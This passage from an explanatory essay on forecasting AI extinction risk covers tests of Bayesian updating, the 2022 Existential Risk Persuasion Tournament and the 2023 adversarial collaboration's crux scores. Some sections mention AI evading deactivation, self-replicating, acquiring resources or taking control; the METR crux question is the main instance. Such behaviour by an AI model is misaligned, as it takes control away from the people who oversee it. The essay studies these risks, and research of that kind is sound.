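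An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 3%, however, can consistently give a probability of up to 97% to her estimate falling to 0.38% one day, since she thinks extinction will probably not happen. How soon it should fall depends on when reassuring evidence arrives, and quiet years may supply very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. One gives a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike after each new delivery of Western weapons, and the other gives no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%. Three safe AI releases should have about as little effect on someone who thinks each generation of AI carries a small risk of disaster.

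These limits are hard to apply to very small numbers, which people often produce without much thought. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then corrects herself to one in 10⁴⁰. She has no new evidence, yet a second earlier she should have thought such an increase almost impossible. When a forecaster makes a jump that the earlier figure nearly ruled out, the earlier figure may have been careless, and Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and keeping the better number.

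### Comparing movement with learning

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test that uses every revision a forecaster makes, whereas the limit on large increases concerns one person and one threshold. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

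In one example, a politician will win an election if he gets through three weeks without a gaffe, and he has a 50% chance of making one each week that he is still in the race. A well-informed observer starts with a credence of 1/8 that he will win.

| What happens | Probability | Observer's credence in a win | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaffe | 1/8 | 1/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 21/64 |
| Gaffe in week 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 → 0 | 1/64 |
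| Gaffe in week 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 → 1/4 → 0 | 5/64 |
| Gaffe in week 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 21/64 |

In the top row, for instance, the movement is (1/8)² + (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 21/64. The four movements, weighted by their probabilities, average 7/64. The observer's uncertainty starts at 1/8 × 7/8, also 7/64, and falls to zero by the end.

The equality follows from the rule on expected credence. If a credence goes from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). Since p′ equals p on average, the difference averages zero.

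People who misjudge the strength of evidence break the equality. Suppose a woman has a credence of 20% in a claim and consults a source that is right 80% of the time, so that its answer has a Bayes factor of 4 one way or the other. She could treat the answer correctly, overreact by treating the factor as 16, or underreact by treating it as 2:

| Her response | Credence if the source says yes | Credence if it says no | Expected movement | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
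|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 5.9% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Overreaction | 80% | 1.5% | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Underreaction | 33% | 11% | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Over many questions, a forecaster who overreacts changes her credences more than what she learns warrants, and one who underreacts changes them less. Forgetting produces a similar pattern to overreaction. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to what they already believed. Their credences keep drifting back towards 50%, even when they have learned nothing that justifies the change. In someone at 0.38%, that drift would look like growing concern about AI.

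Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, so the usual fault on ordinary questions was too much movement. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half.

### Why the test fails on AI extinction

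The test needs a lot of movement to give meaningful results, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total of at least 3. A forecaster who starts at 0.38% and eventually learns the answer has an expected movement of only 0.0038 × 0.9962, or about 0.004. Reaching a total of 3 would therefore take nearly 800 independent questions of that kind, or about 100 if the forecaster started at 3%. The XPT had one question on AI extinction by 2100, and adding forecasters would not substitute for adding questions, because all the forecasters would be reacting to the same events.

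A single series of forecasts that barely changes can never fail the test, because there is always some situation in which a rational person would probably have moved that little. Knowing the outcomes helps, because an observer can add the truth to the end of each series and catch people who were confidently wrong. But for extinction, the record could only contain survival. In the election example, the rare path on which the politician wins contributes three-eighths of the average movement. Without the corresponding extinction path, even perfect updaters would seem to have moved too little.

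People who ignore evidence altogether also pass the test. If a forecaster never opens the reports that others send her, her credences look just like those of a rational person who never received any. Augenblick and Rabin consider this an advantage in some settings, because people can reasonably miss things. For the XPT it is a serious gap, since each camp might suspect the other of not listening.

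### How good forecasters revise

Another approach is to compare how the two camps behave with how the most accurate forecasters do. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who had worked alone in a four-year geopolitical tournament. They measured how often each person revised their forecasts, how large the revisions were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. They then used each person's habits on half of the questions to predict that person's accuracy on the other half.

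Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions did best, scoring about half a standard deviation better than average. Those who made rare, large revisions scored about half a standard deviation worse than average. The typical participant made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points, while existing superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11 points.

Forecasters who made small revisions tended to have accurate first forecasts, which suggests that they had less to correct. Deliberately making smaller revisions didn't help, since accuracy got worse when Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with every revision 30% smaller. Frequent revisers were no better than others at the start but became more accurate over time. People who re-entered the same number more often were slightly less accurate, but among superforecasters this link was too weak to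 distinguish from chance, so confirming 0.38% several times is not in itself evidence of a superforecaster's poor judgement.

Whether forecasters appear to update too much or too little depends on the test. Atanasov and colleagues simulated larger and smaller revisions and found that 65% of participants would have had better final scores with larger ones, and 25% with smaller ones. But the Augenblick and Rabin test, applied to the same tournament, showed too much movement on average, and people who made small revisions came closest to the ideal. Both findings can be true if forecasters move back and forth too much but still don't end up close enough to the correct answer.

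Applying results from these questions to AI extinction is a large extrapolation. Half of the questions were open for less than three months, and news about them often arrived gradually. Atanasov and colleagues also measured revisions in percentage points, so a superforecaster who doubles her estimate from 0.38% to 0.76% would register a change of only 0.38 points.

Laboratory studies can measure errors more directly, because the experimenter knows how strong the evidence is. Most have found that people respond to it too weakly. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that these studies had hardly ever used weak evidence. They showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time (a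 Bayes factor of about 1.8) and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong.

Moving someone from the superforecasters' median to the experts' takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 8. According to the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their results, people would treat such evidence as if its Bayes factor were about 4.6, so a typical person who started at the superforecasters' median would get only to about 1.7%. The participants also gave too little weight to the number of signals they saw. If the case for AI risk consists of many modest pieces of evidence, people might underestimate their combined strength even while overreacting to each one.

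Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock options, where prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. If this carried over to AI, forecasters would be more likely to overreact to this year's news about 2100 than to ignore it. But the options in their data expired within months, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds over decades.

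### Telling failure from justified steadiness

The clearest sign of a failure to update is that a forecaster changes her mind less than her own earlier statements require. If she has said in advance how likely an event is on her own view and on a rival view, Bayes' rule determines how much she should change her confidence in her view when it happens. Philip Tetlock used this approach in a study of political experts that ran for almost twenty years. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, experts who drew on many different ideas made about 59% of the required change. Those who relied on one big idea made 19%, and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

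Conditional forecasts can reveal a mistake before the events they describe happen. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.38% says she would raise it to 2% if AI systems were running whole laboratories by 2030, and gives that a 25% chance. That scenario alone should put her at 0.25 × 2%, or 0.5%, which is already more than her overall forecast. If she says instead that automated laboratories would raise her forecast only to 0.4%, she is justified in barely changing it when they arrive. Her opponents may think she is wrong about what the laboratories imply, but they can't accuse her of ignoring them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration used conditional forecasts to measure how much each possible discovery should be expected to move the two camps.

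The way experts explain a failed prediction can also show a failure to update. Tetlock's experts often said that their prediction had nearly come true, that it was a mistake on the safe side, or that the question hadn't allowed enough time. Almost none of them said that a rival's failed prediction had nearly come true. Any of these excuses may be correct, and asking for more time is often reasonable when the question concerns 2100. It is more convincing from someone who said beforehand when the evidence should appear.

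A forecaster's starting credences should also not predict her average revision across many questions. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this to measure "belief entrenchment" in language models, where a model's prior view predicts the direction in which its reasoning shifts that view. A person would show the same pattern if her high estimates tended to rise and her low ones tended to fall, whatever the news. Comparing different people on a single question doesn't work as well, because the size of a sound revision depends on where each person starts.

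Repeated panels such as LEAP let researchers compare a person's revisions on related questions. A forecaster who sharply raises her estimates of AI progress but leaves her estimate of extinction risk at 0.38% may have failed to connect the two, or may think that progress has little bearing on extinction. Asking her which it is, before the next round of results, would distinguish these explanations. The panel would also need to record fractions of a percent, because rounding to whole percentages would hide a fourfold increase from 0.1% to 0.4%.

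## The 2022 tournament: months of debate and little convergence

On the questions that divided XPT participants most, such as human extinction from AI by 2100, they disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning. The organisers had expected participants to learn from one another's reasoning and end up with similar probabilities, Avital Morris writes in a retrospective with the Forecasting Research Institute.

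### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock's research team sought participants who would write explanations that could persuade others to change their views "in the right direction" (*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*). The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts reverse these numbers, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. But there must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because Peter McCluskey, who took part as one, counts 88 who answered the question on AI extinction (*Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

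The tournament had four stages, which Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes as follows:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined groups of other superforecasters, and experts joined groups of other experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The two sides debated, and everyone could revise again.
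4. Each merged group saw the forecasts and discussions of the other groups, and its members could revise one last time.

Participants discussed the 59 questions in writing, and each team summarised its members' reasons in a document that other teams could read. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and together wrote more than five million words.

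The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

### AI compared with other risks

The groups' final medians for 2100 differ on every risk. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, except in the two rows for all causes, which include all the experts.

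| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% of people | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |

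The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts is almost as large for nuclear weapons as for AI, and it may be even larger for biology. Clancy, who used the XPT to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers, estimates that the yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology implied by the experts' forecasts is 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. AI stands out because both groups consider it the most likely cause of extinction, so the gap in percentage points is much wider.

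Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated. He suggested that this could reflect general views about how fragile the world is or how well governments respond to danger. If so, the disagreement was partly about something broader than AI, and even a decisive argument about AI systems would not have fully resolved it.

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander notes that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed where there was a clear record to extrapolate from, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI. But the experts' forecast for natural plagues was also more than twice the superforecasters', even though the history of such plagues goes back centuries.

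The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk from AI before 2100 in the years after 2050. Their median for extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. For an AI catastrophe, it was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely, at 4% by 2100, but far less likely to lead to extinction. Dividing their medians gives about a 2% chance of extinction if a nuclear catastrophe occurs, compared with 18% for an AI catastrophe.

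The groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. A person can think AI is unlikely to kill everyone and still think too few people are working on the problem.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

For questions beyond 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. They scored better the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

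Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's answer might encourage honest thinking about the question itself. In their basic version, organisers randomly divide a pool of very accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median. Suppose Clara is on one team and expects the other to study the question carefully. Because the division was random, she has no reason to think the other team will read the evidence differently from her, so her best prediction of their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. If everyone reasons like this, nobody can score better by changing only their own answer, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

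Reciprocal scoring also has less useful equilibria. If everyone expects everyone else to write 5%, perhaps because they have all seen that number in the briefing, 5% is each person's best answer, whether or not they have thought about AI. Teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wanted rules that would make such strategies impractical or unattractive, and recommended treating reciprocal scores as an imperfect substitute for accuracy.

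The argument for honesty is weaker in the XPT, because the expert and superforecaster groups were not formed by randomly splitting one pool. An expert who puts the probability of extinction at 20%, and knows that superforecasters are sceptical, should predict a low figure for them whatever she thinks of their reasons. Her score then measures how well she knows their opinions. She can still record 20% as her own forecast, but the scoring gives her no reason to put more work into it.

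McCluskey understood the rule differently, as scoring each person's own forecast against the median of participants they had not interacted with. Anyone who believed this had a reason to move an unusual forecast towards the middle. He worried that the rule rewarded groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that was hard to put into words, although he thought the incentives were weak enough that a wish to be accurate might have prevailed. Such conformity would have made the two groups look more alike than they were, so it can't explain why they kept disagreeing unless people were conforming to their own side.

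Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. There is some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate about near-term events. If that also held for forecasts about 2100, it would be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

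Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The superforecasters' advantage may therefore reflect familiarity rather than greater skill, since they are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. People with typical opinions also find it easier to guess what is typical.

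Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This may reflect poor judgement. But Clara's reasoning also assumes that other thoughtful people will see what she sees. Someone with an unusually high estimate who reasoned the same way would make this mistake even when using the method as its designers intended. This explanation is less convincing for participants who had already seen other people's forecasts.

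### The arguments on each side

Sceptics doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Some thought that current methods would need a fundamental breakthrough, and several teams noted that enthusiasts had a long record of predicting human-level AI too early. Participants who gave higher risks pointed to decades of fast progress with no clear sign of slowing.

The teams also disagreed about how an AI could kill on such a scale. The worried side mentioned new pathogens, self-replicating nanomachines, and overconfident armies that adopt technology they do not understand. Sceptics replied that creating a pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that the world's military powers would try to stop a hostile AI. They expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. The worried side thought people would hand over control anyway because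 AI would be so much more efficient, and that a sudden advance in AI would leave few chances to correct mistakes.

Many sceptics argued that it would be extremely hard to reduce the population below 5,000, the XPT's threshold for extinction. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand live in uncontacted groups. Another compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that neither would pose much threat to an AI or give it a reason to wipe them out.

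The argument over how hard it is to kill the last survivors accounts for little of the gap between the groups. The experts' medians imply a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, and the superforecasters' imply 18%. These figures are only a rough guide to what anyone believed, because a group's two medians can come from different people. The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', mostly because their median for catastrophe was 5.6 times as high. The difference between 25% and 18% adds only a further factor of 1.4. If every superforecaster had accepted the experts' 25%, their median for extinction would have risen only to about 0.5%.

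### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if either of two kinds of AI existed by 2070. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. The other was transformative AI, defined by a year in which the world economy grows to more than 15% above its previous peak. Only some participants replied, including 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts, so their unconditional medians differ slightly from those above.

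| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled under either condition. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from about nine to six once both assumed AGI by 2070, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly about when advanced AI would arrive. A superforecaster who held both of the group's median estimates, 0.225% overall and 1% assuming AGI by 2070, could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. For an expert who held the experts' medians, the limit would be 33%, which is not very different.

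Assuming transformative AI reduced the gap between the groups' medians from a factor of nine to a factor of three, which is half the distance to agreement on a logarithmic scale. This fits well with McCluskey's guess that something like half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. However, the medians come from few experts and many are round numbers, so slightly different answers could have produced a different split.

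By 2200 the ratio is about two. Many superforecasters seem to have thought that AI could be very dangerous but that its worst harms would take longer to occur.

Different expectations about AI's near future explain less of the disagreement. The 2023 report found little or no separation between the groups on three questions about how AI would perform in standard tests in 2030, according to a passage that Alexander reprints from McCluskey's account. The report suggests that superforecasters were not mainly expecting technical progress to slow. McCluskey takes this to mean that much of the disagreement was over whether better test scores reflect growing general intelligence or merely improvement on narrow tasks.

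### How far people moved

McCluskey reports that AI experts and superforecasters came somewhat closer on AI risk during the persuasion stages, even though superforecasters as a group became more sceptical, which moved them away from the experts' opinion. The experts must therefore have lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists in existential risk more broadly showed no clear pattern.

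A narrower gap in percentage points is compatible with Karger and colleagues' conclusion that neither side materially moved the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experts fell from 4% to 3% and the superforecasters from 0.6% to 0.38%. The gap would narrow from 3.4 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio would grow from about seven to about eight. Both groups would have become less worried, and the change would count as convergence if measured in percentage points.

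The drop in the superforecasters' forecasts is odd if they were treating the experts' opinions as evidence, since learning that experts are more worried should raise a forecast. But a superforecaster who had expected the experts to have strong arguments, and then found those arguments weak, would have a good reason to lower their forecast.

People changed their forecasts much more on some concrete questions. For the cost of the computing power used in the largest AI experiment, the AI experts cut their median forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' figure. McCluskey thought the answer to this question had too little bearing on the main dispute to change many minds about catastrophe.

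His own largest revision concerned natural extinction risks. He began at 0.01%, following Toby Ord's low estimates. Then another participant suggested that an alien invasion might count, and the organisers confirmed that it would. He raised his forecast to 2%, a 200-fold increase. A few lines of text can greatly change a very small probability if they mention a possibility the forecaster had left out. Here they also changed what he thought the question covered.

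In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to change their minds. According to Alexander, they mostly didn't.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants often blame the format. McCluskey writes that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but produced very little after the first couple of weeks. He thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and wanted to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The website was so confusing that people often entered forecasts in the wrong order and left them invisible to others, which would have interfered with even the simplest exchange of probabilities.

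Other participants remember being tired, since they had already been working for months by the time superforecasters and experts met. Posting in the discussions was optional, and one participant recalled that only about a third of his group did it. Many people left before the end. Another participant had often changed her mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread, and she wished the teams could have held calls.

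Given these complaints, a better format would probably have produced better discussion. But format problems are a weaker explanation for the gap, because a smaller and more focused project in 2023 had much the same result. Karger told Rodriguez that its participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but still converged very little.

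Team loyalty may also have played a part. Participants had already made forecasts alone and discussed them within their own group before they met the other side. From the second stage on, they were not necessarily anonymous. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the 2023 report with the 2025 journal article, quotes the article as conceding that this "may have been a mistake". Revising a forecast is less embarrassing for someone whose earlier forecast was anonymous. The article suggests keeping judgements anonymous throughout next time, as in many Delphi studies. McCluskey also suspected mild peer pressure, since superforecasters outnumbered experts on most questions. That could help explain why the experts lowered their forecasts, but not why the superforecasters' forecasts stayed low.

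The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released two reviews of the 2023 report. According to the summary in *Deep Analysis*, the first, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), raised concerns about a lack of training, the choice of experts and the effect of people dropping out. It also raised the possibility that participants had anchored on earlier forecasts that the organisers showed them. The material on AI risk listed seven such forecasts, four of them 5%. Anchoring might have kept the experts' forecasts near 5% and discouraged more worried experts from going higher. But the superforecasters saw the same list and ended up more than ten times lower, so anchoring would have to affect experts much more strongly to explain the difference between the groups.

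Perhaps the debate contained little that was new. McCluskey saw few signs that either group knew much about AI risk that he didn't, and other teams' summaries rarely mentioned anything important that his own team had missed. If that was generally true, the arguments had a Bayes factor close to one and people were right not to change their estimates much. But one expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, either by raising considerations they had not thought of or by clearing up misreadings of the questions. A biologist blamed his failure to persuade superforecasters partly on the tournament's rules against sharing dangerous information.

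Winning an argument also did not always change a forecast by much. McCluskey's main success on AI was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, and the problem began to look solvable. But McCluskey suspected there were other doubts behind this one. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires five independent steps and gives each a one-in-three chance, for an overall estimate of 0.4%. If an opponent convinces him that one step is certain, his estimate rises to 1.2%. Convincing him of a second raises it to 3.7%, just above the experts' median.

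Participants who already knew the other side's arguments could still have treated its opinion as evidence, but many did not think their opponents were better informed. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met. A sceptical participant thought most of the worried side had only a superficial understanding of the subject. Alexander, who was not in the tournament, was tempted to lower his 33% estimate of AI extinction because of the participants' credentials, but he found the sceptics' arguments poor and settled on 20% to 25%.

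Karger and colleagues think participants looked for confirmation on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if people sincerely agreed about the 2020s and disagreed about later decades. The superforecasters' estimates rose steeply after 2050, so agreement about 2030 was unlikely to reveal much about either group's reasoning.

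Avital Morris points out that if worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show who is right about 2100. At least some of the XPT's short-range questions had this flaw. The Institute therefore planned stricter debates, in which each side would have to show that it understood the other's arguments before answering them. Both sides would also agree in advance which discoveries in the next few years should change their minds.

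## The adversarial collaboration of 2023: searching for the questions that divide the camps

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive debate about AI, an adversarial collaboration with 22 people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

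The 11 "sceptics" had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the experts in this group. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records, so the two groups did not divide simply into forecasters and experts.

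The organisers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour, up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

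As extra preparation, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned participants had no equivalent introduction to the sceptical case, so if the format favoured either side, it favoured the concerned.

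### How far the forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap narrowed both in percentage points and as a ratio, which fell from 250 to about 170. But someone at 0.12% would still need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200 to reach 20%.

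Even this small convergence depended a lot on chance. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and the concerned participant who began in that position went from 25% to 20%. If that person had not moved, the group's median would have stayed at 25%. The sceptics' median rose because one person went from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason that had little to do with the sceptics. One of these three cut their forecast from 60% to 30%. The fourth had learned that *Homo sapiens* was less to blame for the disappearance of other human species than they had thought. The fifth said the forum discussions and short forecasting exercises had made them think more about futures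 in which AI takes control without immediately killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher, which is how Aumann's theorem suggests people should treat each other's opinions. Another, who had started at one in a hundred million, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that their forecast was already too low, since a present forecast should equal the expected future one, and decided to raise it tenfold.

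### How the study scored cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. The final set had 33 of these quick questions and four more on which participants spent about an hour. All but one concerned events by 2030.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers then worked out the probability of a catastrophe if the answer was no, again using the rule that expected credence stays the same.

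They scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn about the main question by finding out the answer. An event that would transform someone's view has little value of information if they are nearly sure it won't happen. Call the catastrophe U and a yes answer C. The formula is

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

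where D measures the distance between a new probability and an old one:

D(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old)).

D is based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. D is the improvement in that score a person can expect from switching from the old probability to the new one, if the new one is right. The answer to the main question itself would be the most valuable, so Rosenberg and colleagues also express each crux's value as a percentage of that maximum.

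A companion measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which the answer to a question should, on average, reduce the distance between two people's probabilities. That distance is the sum of D in both directions, from the first person's probability to the second's and back. It equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds, so it reflects both the gap in percentage points and the ratio of their odds. A question with a positive value is a convergent crux. A negative value means that the answer should, on average, drive the two people further apart.

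### One crux in detail

The strongest convergent crux concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Some version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next-best question was the best for seven pairs.

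Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake's risk of catastrophe | Yael's risk of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Yael gave a yes a probability of 31.5%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0066 for the change from 22.9% to 30.5%, and 0.0016 for the change to 19.4%. The value of information for Yael is therefore

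0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.0032.

Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.234 for Yael, and the crux provides about 1.35% of that maximum. For Blake, whose forecast would barely change either way, the crux provides about 0.01% of the maximum.

To calculate how far the answer would bring them together, the study needed a single probability of a yes. Blake gave it 15%, and a compromise between the two (the geometric mean of their odds) is 22.2%. The expected gap is then

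0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points,

one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 points.

The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake and Yael's disagreement about how likely a yes is. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's expected credence can't change. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. Two people who give a crux the same probability can't expect its answer to narrow the percentage-point gap between them. A strong convergent crux therefore has to be something the camps already disagree about, and it has to matter to at least one of them. Flint, a sceptic, gave the METR question a 1% chance of a yes, while Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. The answer would remove an expected 23% of their disagreement.

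Blake and Yael would move closer only if the answer was no, since a yes would alarm Yael far more than Blake. They cannot be sure of a no before the deadline at the end of 2030. Until then, quiet years may lower Yael's forecast a little, but any sudden news is likely to widen the gap.

### What the answers could settle by 2030

The table below shows the median answers to six of the questions. As in the XPT, the medians in the same row can come from different people.

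| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
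| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

For each camp, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and the concerned from a change among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of important new evidence. If so, we can learn from these questions whose judgement each camp trusts, but little about what the evidence would be.

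The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to push the camps apart. Of the nine sceptics who answered it, seven would ignore the result. Both camps thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, and that outcome would make the concerned camp more worried.

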